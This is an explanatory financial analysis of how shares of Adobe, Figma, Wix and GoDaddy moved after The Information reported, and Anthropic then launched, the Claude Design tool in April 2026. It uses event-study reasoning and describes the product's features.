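# The fall in software shares on reports of an Anthropic design tool, April 2026

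## What was reported on 14 April 2026, and which companies did it concern?

On 14 April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that the AI company Anthropic would soon release a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a tool for designing websites and presentations. Shares in Adobe, Figma, Wix and GoDaddy, which sell design and website software, fell by a few percent the same day. Anthropic had not yet announced either product. It launched the design tool three days later as Claude Design.

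A fall of that size is not rare for a software company, but this one drew attention because it fitted a worry that had depressed software shares since the start of the year. Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable general AI models. Software companies buy these models and build them into their own products. The worry was that the labs would also sell finished software and take revenue from the incumbents, the established software companies. This view is called the displacement thesis, and the report of 14 April looked to many investors like an instance of it.

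### The report and its retellings

Stephanie Palazzolo wrote the article, based on one unnamed source familiar with the matter. Ashraf (2026), in *ADBE, WIX, FIG, GDDY Stocks Fall*, summarized it eleven minutes before trading closed in New York that day. Anthropic was reportedly preparing Opus 4.7, its next flagship model, and a tool that would let people with or without technical training make presentations, websites, landing pages (the pages visitors reach after clicking an advertisement) and products from descriptions in ordinary language. Both could come out that week. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic Launches New Product Again* (2026), a close paraphrase from the same day, has "product prototypes" instead of "products". Prototypes, meaning working mock-ups of an app or site, is probably the better reading. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to comment.

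These few facts leave out most of what an investor would want to know. VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Is Prepping Opus 4.7 and an AI Design Tool* pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic knew what the tool would cost, or whether it would come free with an existing Claude subscription.

The model was also less of a surprise than the design tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement of 7 April, had already mentioned "an upcoming Claude Opus model", and Gülen (2026) noted that internal references to Opus 4.7 had surfaced in the weeks before.

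Because The Information's articles sit behind a paywall, many people read the story second-hand, in reports that added details, most importantly more competitors. Wallstreetcn named only Gamma, a startup whose software makes presentations from written prompts, and Google Stitch, a free Google tool that turns descriptions into interface designs and code. The Decoder's *Anthropic prepares Opus 4.7 and AI design tool* listed Adobe, Figma and Wix before those two, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s New Design Tool Rivals Adobe and Figma* also led with the established companies. The comparison was plausible. In a brief item the next morning about an Anthropic executive leaving Figma's board, The Information itself wrote that the tool could compete with Figma's offerings.

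PYMNTS went further and wrote that the tool "replaces the starting point" of design work. That is an interpretation of a product no journalist had yet tried, and it should not count as something Palazzolo's source disclosed.

VibeCodeHQ placed the report on Monday, although its own list of sources dates the article to Tuesday 14 April. This error would match the news with the wrong day's share prices. The same post attributed the falls to doubts among analysts at the brokerage BTIG about AI's effect on creative software. But Ashraf dated BTIG's note to Monday 13 April, the day before the report, so the analysts were not responding to it.

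### Anthropic in April 2026

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it earns most of its money by selling businesses access to its Claude models. On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) reported run-rate revenue above $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Run-rate revenue, also called annualized revenue, is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to a full year. More than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million on an annualized basis, twice as many as in February.

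Adobe, by far the largest of the four incumbents, had revenue of $23.77 billion in its 2025 financial year, according to PYMNTS. The comparison favours Anthropic because its figure is an annualised rate, while Adobe's is revenue from a completed year. Even so, Anthropic was not a small newcomer next to Adobe.

The design tool would run on Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In its *Project Glasswing* announcement, Anthropic said it was keeping Mythos from general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Eleven partner organizations, including Apple and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others could use it to look for weaknesses in important software. VibeCodeHQ called Mythos a cybersecurity model, but Anthropic described it as a general-purpose one.

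On the day of the design report, Business Insider wrote that venture capital firms had offered to invest in Anthropic at valuations as high as $800 billion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic draws VC interest at up to US$800 billion valuation*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) added that Anthropic had so far resisted the offers. In February, Anthropic had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money, or $380 billion after it.

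The public could not buy Anthropic's shares on an exchange in April. The company went public only in November 2026, according to a photo caption in *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026). Gamma was also private, and Stitch is a tiny part of Google. An investor who believed the report therefore had few direct ways to act on it, and the most obvious was to sell shares in the listed design and website companies.

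### What the four companies sell and how they charge

All four companies earn most of their revenue from subscriptions. Software that customers use over the internet and pay for by subscription is called software as a service, or SaaS. How a SaaS company counts its customers determines what kind of AI product could hurt it.

Figma makes a browser-based tool that teams use to design the screens of apps and websites together, comment on them and hand them to programmers. PYMNTS repeated an estimate that Figma holds 80 to 90% of the market for interface design, without explaining how it was calculated. Figma's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator, also lists Figma Slides for presentations and Figma Make, which turns a written prompt into a prototype or a full web app. In 2025 the company also launched Figma Sites, which publishes designs as live websites, and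 Figma Buzz for marketing material.

Figma charges a monthly fee for each seat, or paid user account, and the fee depends on the user's role. *Figma seat roles & cost*, a price list that the state of Massachusetts publishes for its agencies, lists seats at $90 a month for designers, $35 for developers and $5 for members of the wider product team. People who only view and comment pay nothing. Small teams pay much less. CostBench's *Figma Pricing 2026* (2026) lists $16, $12 and $3 for the same three roles.

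A hypothetical department with four designers, six developers and ten product managers would pay $620 a month at the Massachusetts rates, including $360 for the four designers. Figma's income from such a customer depends heavily on how many designers the customer employs and hardly at all on how much designing they do.

Figma had begun to loosen that link before April. Its finance chief, Praveer Melwani, told Fortune (2026) that seats came with an allowance of AI credits, and that from March 2026 users who used up the allowance had to buy more. Anthropic was moving the same way with its business customers. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had replaced a flat fee of up to $200 per user per month with a $20 base fee plus charges for use.

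PYMNTS wrote that Figma's and Adobe's AI features assume the user is a trained designer, and that Anthropic's tool would not. But Figma was already courting the non-designers Anthropic's tool was meant for, and its own figures are hard to reconcile with PYMNTS's description. Developers, product managers, marketers and other non-designers made up about two-thirds of Figma's monthly users in the last quarter of 2025, and Figma told investors that non-designers had created nearly 60% of that year's Figma Make files.

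Adobe sells Photoshop for editing images, Illustrator for drawing, Premiere for video and Acrobat for PDF documents, as well as marketing software for large companies. Its customers, from students to multinationals, subscribe to a single application or a bundle. Businesses pay for each user, so Adobe too depends on the number of users. It has built its own image-generating AI, Firefly, into its main programs. The tool described in the reports was closest to Adobe Express, a simpler product for people who want to make a presentable flyer, slide deck or web page without learning Photoshop. Adobe is weak in interface design. It agreed to buy Figma for $20 billion in 2022 but abandoned the deal in December 2023 after European and British regulators objected.

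Wix, an Israeli company, lets people who cannot program build a website from a template or a description. Most of its customers are small businesses and self-employed people. A basic site is free, but a site with its own web address or an online shop requires a subscription. GoDaddy has similar customers. It is the largest seller of domain names, the website addresses that customers renew for a fee, and it also sells hosting, email and a website builder.

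Wix charges by the website and GoDaddy largely by the domain or service, so neither depends much on how many designers a customer employs. They lose revenue when the customer gets the website elsewhere, though GoDaddy is partly protected because a site made by Claude still needs a domain name.

Set against the outputs that Palazzolo's source described, the overlap looks like this:

| What the tool would make | Products the four companies already sold |
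|---|---|
| Presentations | Figma Slides, Adobe Express |
| Websites | Wix, GoDaddy's website builder, Figma Sites |
| Landing pages | Wix, GoDaddy's website builder, Figma Sites, Adobe Express |
| Product prototypes | Figma Design, Figma Make |

Figma is the only one of the four companies with a product in every row, and according to VibeCodeHQ's figures, its shares also fell the most. The overlap with Adobe is peripheral to its business, because nothing in the report concerned professional photo or video editing.

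### Why a report could move the shares

The four companies had not lost any sales to the tool by the afternoon of 14 April, since it was not yet on the market. Their shares could still fall because a share is a claim on part of a company's future profits, and its price is what other people will pay for that claim. Profits far in the future count for less than profits now. To an investor who wants a return of 10% a year, $100 of profit due in ten years is worth about $39 today. But there are many future years, and for a growing company their profits usually make up most of the share price. News that lowers expectations for the 2030s therefore lowers the price at once, even if this year's sales don't change.

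Investors will pay slightly less for a share if they think a bad outcome has become slightly more likely, even if they aren't convinced it will happen. VibeCodeHQ described the market as pricing in the possibility that Anthropic would enter the business. It is hard to conclude much more than that from a fall of a few percent after a report based on one unnamed source.

Share prices also reflect the risks that investors already know about. In its annual report two months earlier, Figma had named competitive developments in AI as a risk to its business. In January, The Information had reported that investors feared AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would erode seat-based pricing. According to Ashraf's figures, the four shares had lost between 33% (Adobe) and 84% (Figma) over the preceding year, though Figma had been listed only since July 2025. Much of the fear was already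 reflected in the prices before Palazzolo's article appeared, so the article could move them only to the extent that it added to that fear.

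## How far did the shares fall, and how much of it was due to the report?

By the close of trading on 14 April, Adobe's shares had fallen 1.9%, GoDaddy's 3.2% and Figma's 4.0%. Wix's were down between 2% and 5% during the afternoon. Some headlines gave larger falls because journalists wrote them before the shares partly recovered. But the wider market rose strongly that day, so the companies' shares did worse relative to the market than these figures suggest. The report probably explains part of that gap, but it is hard to say how much, since Figma's shares in particular were already moving by about 5% a day.

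### The published figures and the closing prices

The Information reported that shares in Adobe, Wix and Figma fell "more than two percent". Ashraf reported falls of 2–3% for all four companies. AllMind's *Figma and Wix shares tumble as Anthropic targets AI web design market*, which repeats numbers from the financial site Investing.com, gave falls of 6% for Figma, 4.7% for Wix, 3% for GoDaddy and 2.7% for Adobe.

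These figures differ mainly because they were taken at different times on the same afternoon. An intraday move compares the price at some point during trading with the previous day's close, so it depends on when the journalist looked. The site StreetInsider ran the Investing.com headline at 2:24 PM in New York, and Ashraf's article went up at 3:49 PM. A closing move compares the day's last price with the previous day's, and it is the better measure here because its timing is fixed and anyone can check it.

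Adobe closed at $235.66, down 1.85% from $240.11 on Monday, according to ChartExchange. "More than two percent" therefore can't be a closing figure for Adobe. By the end of the day, the shares had recovered nearly a third of the 2.7% fall reported in the headlines.

Figma closed at $19.17 on Monday and $18.41 on Tuesday, a fall of 4.0%, according to Twelve Data. Tuesday's low was $17.65, 7.9% below Monday's close. The "% Change" column in Twelve Data's price table shows −6.31% for Tuesday, but it measures from that day's opening price of $19.65 rather than Monday's close, so it doesn't confirm the 6% in the headlines. Twelve Data's closes may be off by a cent or so. For 6 April it lists $21.43, while AlphaQuery's *Figma, Inc. (FIG)* lists $21.42. An error of that size would change the 4.0% by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

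GoDaddy fell from $81.95 to $79.32, according to Stock Alarm, a drop of 3.2%. Of these three stocks, only GoDaddy had fallen further by the close than Investing.com reported.

There is no reliable figure for Wix's closing move on Tuesday, only the intraday figures of 2–3% and 4.7%. EODHD's *Wix.Com Ltd (WIX NASDAQ) stock market data APIs* lists the shares at about $65.30 on Monday, apparently during trading, and Yahoo Finance's *Is Wix.com Ltd. (WIX) A Good Stock To Buy Now?* lists them at $70.16 on Wednesday, but neither price shows how much they moved on Tuesday.

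### What the shares would have done anyway

A share can fall on the day of a report for unrelated reasons, and other good news that day can offset part of the fall caused by the report. Economists try to account for this with an event study. They estimate what the share would have returned without the report, subtract that from its actual return, and check whether the difference is large compared with the share's usual movements.

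The researcher first chooses a window, the period over which to measure the change in share price. A short window keeps out unrelated news but can miss investors who react late. One trading day is common for news with a known date.

The next step is to estimate the expected return. The crudest estimate is that the share would have matched a market index. A better one allows for the fact that some shares regularly swing more than the market does. A share's beta is the amount it tends to move when the market moves by 1%, and the researcher estimates it from prices in the months before the event. The share's expected return is then roughly beta times the index's return. Whatever is left over is the abnormal return:

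abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The choice of benchmark matters for 14 April because the wider market rose that day. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, gained 1.18% and the Nasdaq Composite, which is weighted towards technology, gained 1.96%, according to CNN Newsource's *Stocks Close Higher Tuesday as Nasdaq Leads Gains* (2026). Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/14/2026* (2026) attributed the rally to hopes that the United States and Iran would try again to negotiate an end to their war.

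Adobe's return was −1.85%. If it would otherwise have matched the S&P 500's 1.18% rise, its abnormal return was about −3.0 percentage points. Against the Nasdaq, it was about −3.8 points. Google Finance gave Adobe's beta as 1.42 in June 2026. With that beta, Adobe should have risen by about 1.7%, so its abnormal return was about −3.5 points. A June beta is not ideal because it includes prices from after the event, but by all three estimates Adobe did about 3 to 4 points worse than expected from the market alone.

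### Whether that is unusual

A gap of 3 points would be remarkable for a water utility but ordinary for a newly listed technology company, whose shares move more from day to day. Researchers usually compare the gap with the standard deviation of the share's daily returns. If returns followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of them would fall within one standard deviation of the average and 95% within two. Researchers therefore tend to take an abnormal return seriously once it exceeds about two standard deviations.

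Data providers mostly quote volatility per year. Dividing by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, converts it to a daily figure. AlphaQuery put Figma's volatility over the 20 trading days to 6 April at 73.7% a year, or 4.6% a day. GoDaddy's was 2.5% a day, based on closing prices for the 30 trading days before the report. AlphaQuery's *GoDaddy Inc. (GDDY)* gives about 2.4% for a period that includes the event. Adobe's can be estimated at 2.1% a day from Twelve Data's prices for its London-traded shares between 24 April and 22 May. Prices from the weeks before 14 April would be better, but the estimate is probably not far wrong.

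| | Change on 14 April | Gap to S&P 500 (points) | Gap to Nasdaq (points) | Normal daily move | S&P gap in normal daily moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | −1.9% | −3.0 | −3.8 | 2.1% | 1.5 |
| Figma | −4.0% | −5.1 | −5.9 | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| GoDaddy | −3.2% | −4.4 | −5.2 | 2.5% | 1.7 |

None of the three companies' falls reaches two standard deviations when measured against the S&P 500, though GoDaddy's just does against the Nasdaq. These ratios are a little too low because they use the standard deviation of raw returns. The proper divisor is the standard deviation of abnormal returns, which is smaller because it excludes market movements. Using it might well put GoDaddy, and perhaps Adobe, above two standard deviations, but Figma would need a much larger correction.

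Figma fell the most of the three companies, and it had the most to fear from the reported tool because its products overlapped with it most. Yet its fall was the least unusual by its own standards. Its shares had moved by more than 4.0% on each of the four previous trading days, falling 5.0%, 5.4% and 4.8% from Wednesday to Friday and then rising 5.6% on Monday. Someone looking only at Figma's closing prices would not have picked out 14 April.

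GoDaddy's fall was not so rare either. In the 46 trading days before the report, starting on 5 February, its shares fell by more than 3.2% five times, or about once every two weeks. But the fall on 14 April looks odd because the market rose by more than 1% that day, which it may not have done on the other five.

Wix's case is probably similar to Figma's. AlphaQuery's *Wix.com Ltd. (WIX)* puts Wix's volatility at 76.9% a year, or 4.8% a day, over the 60 trading days to 20 April. If Wix closed down between 2% and 4.7%, it trailed the S&P 500 by 3.2 to 5.9 percentage points, which is about one normal day's movement. The volatility figure is slightly inflated because it includes a jump from $68.24 on 17 April to $75.55 on 20 April.

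The four falls together are stronger evidence than one, but they are not independent. The companies are in the same sector, many of the same funds own them, and something that hurts one on a given day will often hurt them all.

### The missing comparison with software

For that reason, the S&P 500 is not really the right benchmark. Software shares had diverged from the rest of the market long before April. By 9 April, the iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV), which tracks software shares, had lost more than 27% since the start of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite was up 1.7% for the year by the close on 14 April.

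The trading day before the report shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. On Monday 13 April, IGV rose 5.4%, its best day in over a year, according to Stocktwits' *Oracle Stock Tops S&P 500 Winners Today*. The S&P 500 rose only about 1.0%. Figma rose 5.6% that day, an abnormal return of 4.6 points against the S&P 500 but just 0.2 points against IGV. Comparing Figma only with the S&P 500 would have suggested that the company had good news of its own, when the whole sector had risen.

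The same could be true in reverse for Tuesday. The market summaries from the Associated Press and CNN Newsource cover only the broad indexes, so this calculation lacks IGV's return for 14 April. A fall in the software sector of 1.9% would fully explain Adobe's decline without the report, but it would take 3.2% to explain GoDaddy's and 4.0% to explain Figma's. A 4% sector fall is hard to believe on a day when, according to CNN Newsource, technology shares led the market up. A 1% fall is much easier to believe, and it would shrink Adobe's abnormal return from −3.0 to −0.9 points, less than half of a normal day's movement. Figma would still have trailed the sector by 3 points and GoDaddy by 2.2.

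Even a comparison with the software sector could understate the report's effect. If the report lowered software shares generally, because investors wondered which business Anthropic would enter next, then IGV's return includes part of that effect, and subtracting it leaves that part out.

### Monday's rally and other explanations

The rally of 13 April is also the most serious alternative explanation for the falls of 14 April. Software shares had been falling for most of the previous week. On Thursday 9 April, IGV closed at its lowest since November 2023, and Adobe touched $233.09, its lowest price since January 2019. On Monday 13 April, Oracle gained nearly 13%, ServiceNow 7.3% and CrowdStrike 6.1%, and Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush, told clients that the "Anthropic fear trade" was beginning to unwind in software and cybersecurity. Adobe ended that day about 3% above its Thursday low.

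After a jump like that, some shareholders sell to lock in the gain. This profit-taking can push a share price down even without bad news. GoDaddy fits this explanation closely. It gained $2.66 on Monday and lost $2.63 on Tuesday. Figma lost about three-quarters of its Monday gain on Tuesday.

But Adobe and Figma were up early on Tuesday, which profit-taking does not explain. Adobe was trading at $242.08 two minutes before the market opened, 0.8% above Monday's close. Figma opened 2.5% higher and reached a high of $20.24, a gain of 5.6%. GoDaddy was up 2.1% at its highest. So investors extended Monday's rally for part of the day before selling. Figma's high and low for the session were nearly 13% apart. Daily prices do not show which came first, but Figma was up at the opening and down 6% in the early afternoon, so the high probably came in the morning and the low after the news.

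How well this fits the report depends on when The Information published it. The article was out by 2:24 PM, but accounts of that afternoon say only that it appeared on Tuesday. If Figma was still up 3% when the article appeared, its shares then fell nearly 7% by the close, and the 4.0% closing move understates the fall. If the shares were already 3% below Monday's close, the article can account for a fall of only about 1%. Minute-by-minute prices and an exact time of publication would distinguish these cases far better than refining the daily calculation.

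Another useful check would be how Monday's other big winners, such as Oracle and CrowdStrike, traded on Tuesday, since the reported tool did not directly threaten databases or security software. If those shares also fell back, profit-taking would look like the main cause of Tuesday's falls, but if they held their gains while the design and website companies fell, the report would look like the main cause.

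Both explanations can be right, because an investor with a quick gain in a share they were already nervous about needs little persuading to sell.

BTIG's research note is a weaker explanation for the falls. On Monday the brokerage began covering Adobe and Figma with a "Neutral" rating, advising clients neither to buy nor to sell, and set no price target for either. According to Ashraf, BTIG said it wanted to be more confident about how AI would reshape creative work before recommending Adobe. But professional investors generally see such notes on the day they come out, and Figma rose 5.6% that day. The new ratings also did not cover GoDaddy, whose fall was the most unusual of the three. At most, the note made some shareholders readier to sell when the report appeared.

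Wix also had its own problems in April. AllMind's *Why Wix.com Stock Plummeted in April* lists downgrades by the banks UBS and Citizens and an unpopular buyback, in which Wix spent more than $1.6 billion on over 17.5 million of its own shares. It paid roughly $91 a share, and the shares traded at about $65 in the middle of the month. These events help explain why Wix lost more than 17% in April, but without their dates, we can't tell whether they affected the shares on the 14th.

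The report more likely than not pushed these shares down, given the timing within the day and the strength of the wider market. The gaps in the table, 3 to 5 points against the S&P 500, are reasonable middle estimates of its effect, but the errors are as large as the estimates. The range within two standard deviations of the estimate is about −7 to +1 points for Adobe, whose estimate is −3.0, and about −14 to +4 for Figma.

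### Wednesday and Thursday

The shares recovered almost at once. On Wednesday 15 April, Figma rose 10.4% to $20.33 and GoDaddy rose 3.8% to $82.33. By Thursday's close, Figma was at $20.32 and GoDaddy at $84.26, 6.0% and 2.8% above their closes on the Monday before the report. Adobe traded at $254.51 during Thursday's session, according to Trading Economics' *Adobe Systems Stock Price Hits 4-week High* (2026), which was also 6.0% above its Monday close. Wix was at $70.16 on Wednesday, also well above its Monday price.

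The result therefore depends heavily on the window chosen. Figma lost 4.0% over one day but gained 6.1% over two. A longer window would be better if investors needed time to digest the report and decided on Wednesday that they had overreacted. There are some signs of this. While the shares were still falling on Tuesday, Ashraf found that the mood among private investors on Stocktwits, a social network for traders, was "bullish" on Adobe, GoDaddy and Figma. One user called the sell-off a signal to buy, though another thought Claude would put Adobe and Figma out of business.

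However, a longer window also lets in more news. At 6 AM on Wednesday, before the market opened, Adobe (2026) announced Firefly AI Assistant, which carries out multi-step tasks across Adobe's programs when a user describes the result they want. Nellis (2026) reported in *Adobe releases AI assistant for creative tools* that it will work with Anthropic's Claude. This could have reassured investors who had sold Adobe on Tuesday for fear of Anthropic. Some of Adobe's rise may well be a response to this news, and that part should not be counted as a reaction to Tuesday's report.

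Adobe's announcement does not obviously explain why Figma rose 10% on the same day. If anything, Figma's own news was bad, since The Information reported that morning that Mike Krieger, an Anthropic executive, had left Figma's board. The rise may have been a continuation of Monday's recovery in software, or it may have been ordinary volatility. Random movements accumulate with the square root of time, so a share that normally moves 4.6% in a day will normally move about 8% in three. Figma's 6.0% gain between Monday and Thursday was well within the normal three-day range, and its 4.0% fall on Tuesday was within the normal one-day range.

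By Thursday these shares were back to at least Monday's prices, but the report may still have had a lasting effect, because nobody can observe what the prices would have been without it. If the sector's rebound and Adobe's announcement raised Adobe's shares by 9% and the report lowered them by 3%, the result would look much the same as if the other news had raised them by about 6% and the report had no effect. Figma's recovery lasted only until Friday 17 April, when Anthropic launched Claude Design and the shares closed at $18.90, below their price before the report.

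## What did Anthropic release, and how did the shares respond to the launch?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on Thursday 16 April and Claude Design the next day. The Information had correctly reported both products and the week of their release. Figma's shares barely moved on Thursday. On Friday they rose by as much as 5.6% before closing about 7% lower, while Adobe's lost about 1.5%. Figma's shares fell further on the launch than on the report, although investors had known for three days that the tool was probably coming.

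### Opus 4.7

Anthropic presented Opus 4.7 mainly as better at programming, but two other changes mattered more for design. The model accepted images of up to about 3.75 megapixels, more than three times the limit for earlier Claude models, and Anthropic called it "more tasteful and creative" in making interfaces, slides and documents. Higher resolution helps when a model checks a web page from a screenshot, because it may miss a misaligned button in a coarse image.

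The price stayed at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. However, the new model splits text differently, so the same text can take up to 35% more tokens. Input that used to cost $5 could now cost up to $6.75.

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), the release of Opus 4.7 followed weeks of complaints that the previous model, Opus 4.6, had quietly got worse. Some users suspected Anthropic of saving computing power for Mythos, but the company denied it. Anthropic's own chart showed Opus 4.7 ahead of OpenAI's and Google's models on several benchmarks.

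Claude Opus 4.7 was only slightly better than Opus 4.6 in general ability. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. Its page *Claude Opus 4.7* gives the model 157 points, compared with 156 for Opus 4.6 and 160 for an OpenAI model from March. It ranked third of 176 models at its release. The model alone gave investors in design software little reason to change their minds, which is consistent with Figma's shares being flat on Thursday.

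### One job in Claude Design

Suppose a product manager at an online bank wants four phone screens that lead a new customer through opening an account. When the bank's team first sets up the tool, Claude reads the team's code and design files and builds a design system from them, which is a shared set of colours, typefaces and reusable parts such as buttons and forms. Every later project uses this system automatically, so the new screens should look like the bank's existing app. But the tool's help page, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Design*, warns that a messy codebase or an incomplete design file will show up in the output.

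The product manager then describes the screens in ordinary language, and can attach Word, PowerPoint or Excel files or capture elements from the bank's website so that the prototype resembles the real product. Anthropic recommends stating the goal, layout, content and audience. Claude may ask about anything missing, and it then puts a first version on a canvas beside the conversation.

Most of the work is revising the design. The product manager could ask Claude in the conversation to reorder the screens, click on a button to leave a comment asking for it to be larger, or retype a heading themselves. Claude also makes sliders that adjust spacing, colour and layout as the user drags them. If the product manager chooses wider spacing for one screen, they can ask Claude to apply it to the other three.

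Colleagues can open the design through a link, and those with editing rights can change it or join a group conversation with Claude. At launch, users could export the result to the online design service Canva, or as a PDF, a PowerPoint file or HTML, the code that browsers display as a web page. For app screens, the more important option is to have Claude package the design for Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. The user starts the programming with a single instruction, and the bank's developers start from the design's code instead of rebuilding it from a picture.

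Claude Design could produce every output in Ashraf's summary of the report, though it could make products only as prototypes. It also included the design system, shared editing and the handoff to programmers, which early accounts of The Information's article did not mention. All three are part of the work that teams do in Figma. Claude Design could also produce web pages, but with the launch version's export options, a small business still had to arrange hosting and a domain name. The launched tool was therefore closer to Figma's business and further from GoDaddy's than the one described in the report.

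Anthropic also said that professional designers rarely had time to prototype a dozen directions. TechCentral.ie's *Figma and Adobe shares fall after Anthropic releases design tool* (2026) described the tool as primarily for people without a design background. Anthropic aimed it at both groups, with examples ranging from designers testing an interactive prototype to founders making a pitch deck.

### Limits and early verdicts

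Anthropic released Claude Design as a research preview, an early version still under development. Only subscribers to Claude's paid plans could use it. They paid nothing extra, which settled one of the questions open since Tuesday, but their designs counted towards their usage limits, and they had to enable extra usage to go beyond those. For companies on the Enterprise plan, the tool was off until an administrator enabled it, so many of the large organizations that buy the most Figma seats could not have switched to it on launch day.

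TechCentral.ie found that early users responded positively to the tool, and judged its quality good enough to compete with Canva, Google Stitch and the app-building services Lovable and Replit. But some users complained that it used tokens inefficiently, according to *Anthropic overhauled Claude Design to fix the handoff* (2026), and Anthropic later changed it in response.

Anthropic's product designers immediately began using an early version to make interactive prototypes, according to the designer who built it in Anthropic's *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it to explore*. The designer explains that making a clickable prototype in older tools requires someone to draw every state of every screen and connect them by hand. A login screen alone might need versions for an empty form, a wrong password and a forgotten one. With Claude Design, the user supplies the material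 and asks Claude to make it work. The designer is not a neutral judge, but the methods do differ, because Claude writes code that can respond to a click and does not have to draw each response as a separate picture.

*Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* gave a more sceptical assessment, based on a recording of the traffic between a browser and Anthropic during one session. The recording contained 30,240 characters of standing instructions and 55 tools that the model could call. The piece concluded that Anthropic had no secret weapon, and that Claude Code would produce most of the same output for anyone willing to write good enough instructions. Browser traffic can't reveal how Anthropic trained the model, so the recording doesn't rule out special training for design. But the conclusion is plausible, because the product began with Anthropic's designer putting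 the company's brand guide and design principles into prompts, then turning them into a small internal prototype.

If that is right, a competitor with access to a similar model could copy much of Claude Design. That should reassure Figma a little, since it already buys such models. But it also means that an AI lab can enter an established software market with very little work, which could reasonably worry an investor more because it applies to many companies besides Figma.

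### The shares on Friday 17 April

Figma and Adobe shares rose before they fell. Reuters' *BUZZ-Figma slides after Anthropic unveils Claude Design* (2026), published during trading, reported Figma down 6.4% at $19.03 after gaining as much as 5.6%, and Adobe down 0.7% at $246.49 after gaining as much as 2.4%. Both had fallen further by the close. Figma closed at $18.90, down from $20.32 on Thursday, and TechCentral.ie reported losses for the day of 6.9% for Figma and 1.5% for Adobe.

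Figma fell about 12% from its high that day to its close, but measuring from the day's highest price exaggerates the fall. Its closing move of about 7% was one and a half times its normal daily movement of 4.6%, and more unusual than its fall on the day of the report. Adobe's 1.5% move was smaller than on a normal day. These figures are not adjusted for the market's movement that day.

Adobe also stayed above its price from before the report. The Reuters figures imply that it closed at about $248 on Thursday and about $244.50 on Friday, nearly 2% higher than on Monday 13 April. Figma ended Friday 1.4% lower than on Monday.

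The launch-day share figures circulating for Wix and GoDaddy are wrong. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* reports that Wix fell 4.7%, GoDaddy 3% and Adobe 2.7% on launch day, 17 April, but these figures match those Investing.com published on the afternoon of 14 April. Only the article's figure for Figma, a fall of about 7%, is from the 17th.

No reliable figure is available for how much GoDaddy or Wix shares moved on Friday alone. AlphaQuery lists GoDaddy at $87.61 on Monday 20 April, 4.0% above its close on the day before the launch, so by then it had more than recovered any loss from Friday. Wix closed at $68.24 on Friday, 2.7% below the $70.16 that Yahoo Finance listed for Wednesday, but it may have fallen on Thursday, on Friday or on both days. On Monday it rose 10.7% to $75.55, more than twice its normal daily movement. A rise that large probably had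 a separate cause.

### Why a launch that investors expected moved the price again

If the shares already reflected the launch, it should not have moved them again. One possibility is that investors had doubted the report. If L is the fall that a certain launch would justify, and p is the probability that investors gave to the launch after reading the report, then the fall divides between the two days like this:

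fall on the report = p × L

fall on the launch = (1 − p) × L

Figma fell 4% on the report and 7% on the launch. That makes L 11% and p about 36%, so investors would have thought The Information more likely to be wrong than right. This is hard to believe of a publication with good sources. It is even harder to believe by Friday, because Opus 4.7 had come out on Thursday, as the same article had predicted, and that should have removed much of the remaining doubt. If doubt about the launch had been holding Figma's price up, the shares should have fallen on Thursday, but they closed only one cent lower.

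The calculation is fragile. A share that normally moves 4.6% a day could easily have fallen 7% on Tuesday and 4% on Friday with the same news, and p would then be 64%. Still, doubt about whether the tool existed was probably not the main reason for Friday's fall.

Uncertainty about what the tool would do is a more likely explanation. On Tuesday, investors had only one unnamed source's list of what it could produce. On Friday, they could read that Claude Design used a company's own components, let colleagues edit together, passed designs to programmers and came with a subscription that many customers already had. Nearly all of this was worse news for Figma than for the other three companies. That fits the share price moves, with Figma down 7%, Adobe down 1.5% and GoDaddy higher by Monday. If investors had simply feared AI in general that day, the four stocks should have moved more alike.

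Claude could already make designs and interfaces before the launch, and Anthropic had offered a PowerPoint add-in since February. Keegan, in *Anthropic launches “Claude Design,” sending shares of Figma and Adobe down*, wrote that a dedicated app signalled a major new piece of Anthropic's strategy for business customers. On this reading, Claude's design ability mattered less than Anthropic's decision to sell it as a product, which usually brings updates and a sales effort. But the report had already disclosed that decision, so the decision can explain only part of the second fall.

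Figma's recent gains and the publicity around the launch may have added to the fall. The shares had risen more than 10% since Tuesday's close and were up again on Friday morning, so recent buyers had profits to protect when the news came. The launch also reached far more people than the paywalled report, since anyone could read Anthropic's announcement and many subscribers could try the tool within hours. Investors who had missed or dismissed the story on Tuesday could now react to it, and others could react to the falling price.

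A fall caused mainly by attention should fade within days, as the one on 14 April did. GoDaddy's and Wix's prices on Monday are consistent with that, but they are weak evidence about Figma, whose business the launched product threatened more directly. The product's breadth is the most convincing of these explanations because it accounts for the differences between the companies, but the evidence for it is one day's trading and a fall in Figma's shares that chance alone would produce fairly often.

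### April as a whole

Over April, Figma's shares fell about 16% and Wix's more than 17%, while the S&P 500 gained nearly 10%. The timing of the falls does not support attributing them entirely to the launch of Claude Design.

Figma's shares fell about 14% in the three trading days from 8 to 10 April, before The Information published anything about the tool. They fell 1.4% from the close on Monday 13 April to the close on Friday 17 April, a period that includes both the report and the launch. A 10% gain on the Wednesday offset most of the losses from the two bad days, one before it and one after.

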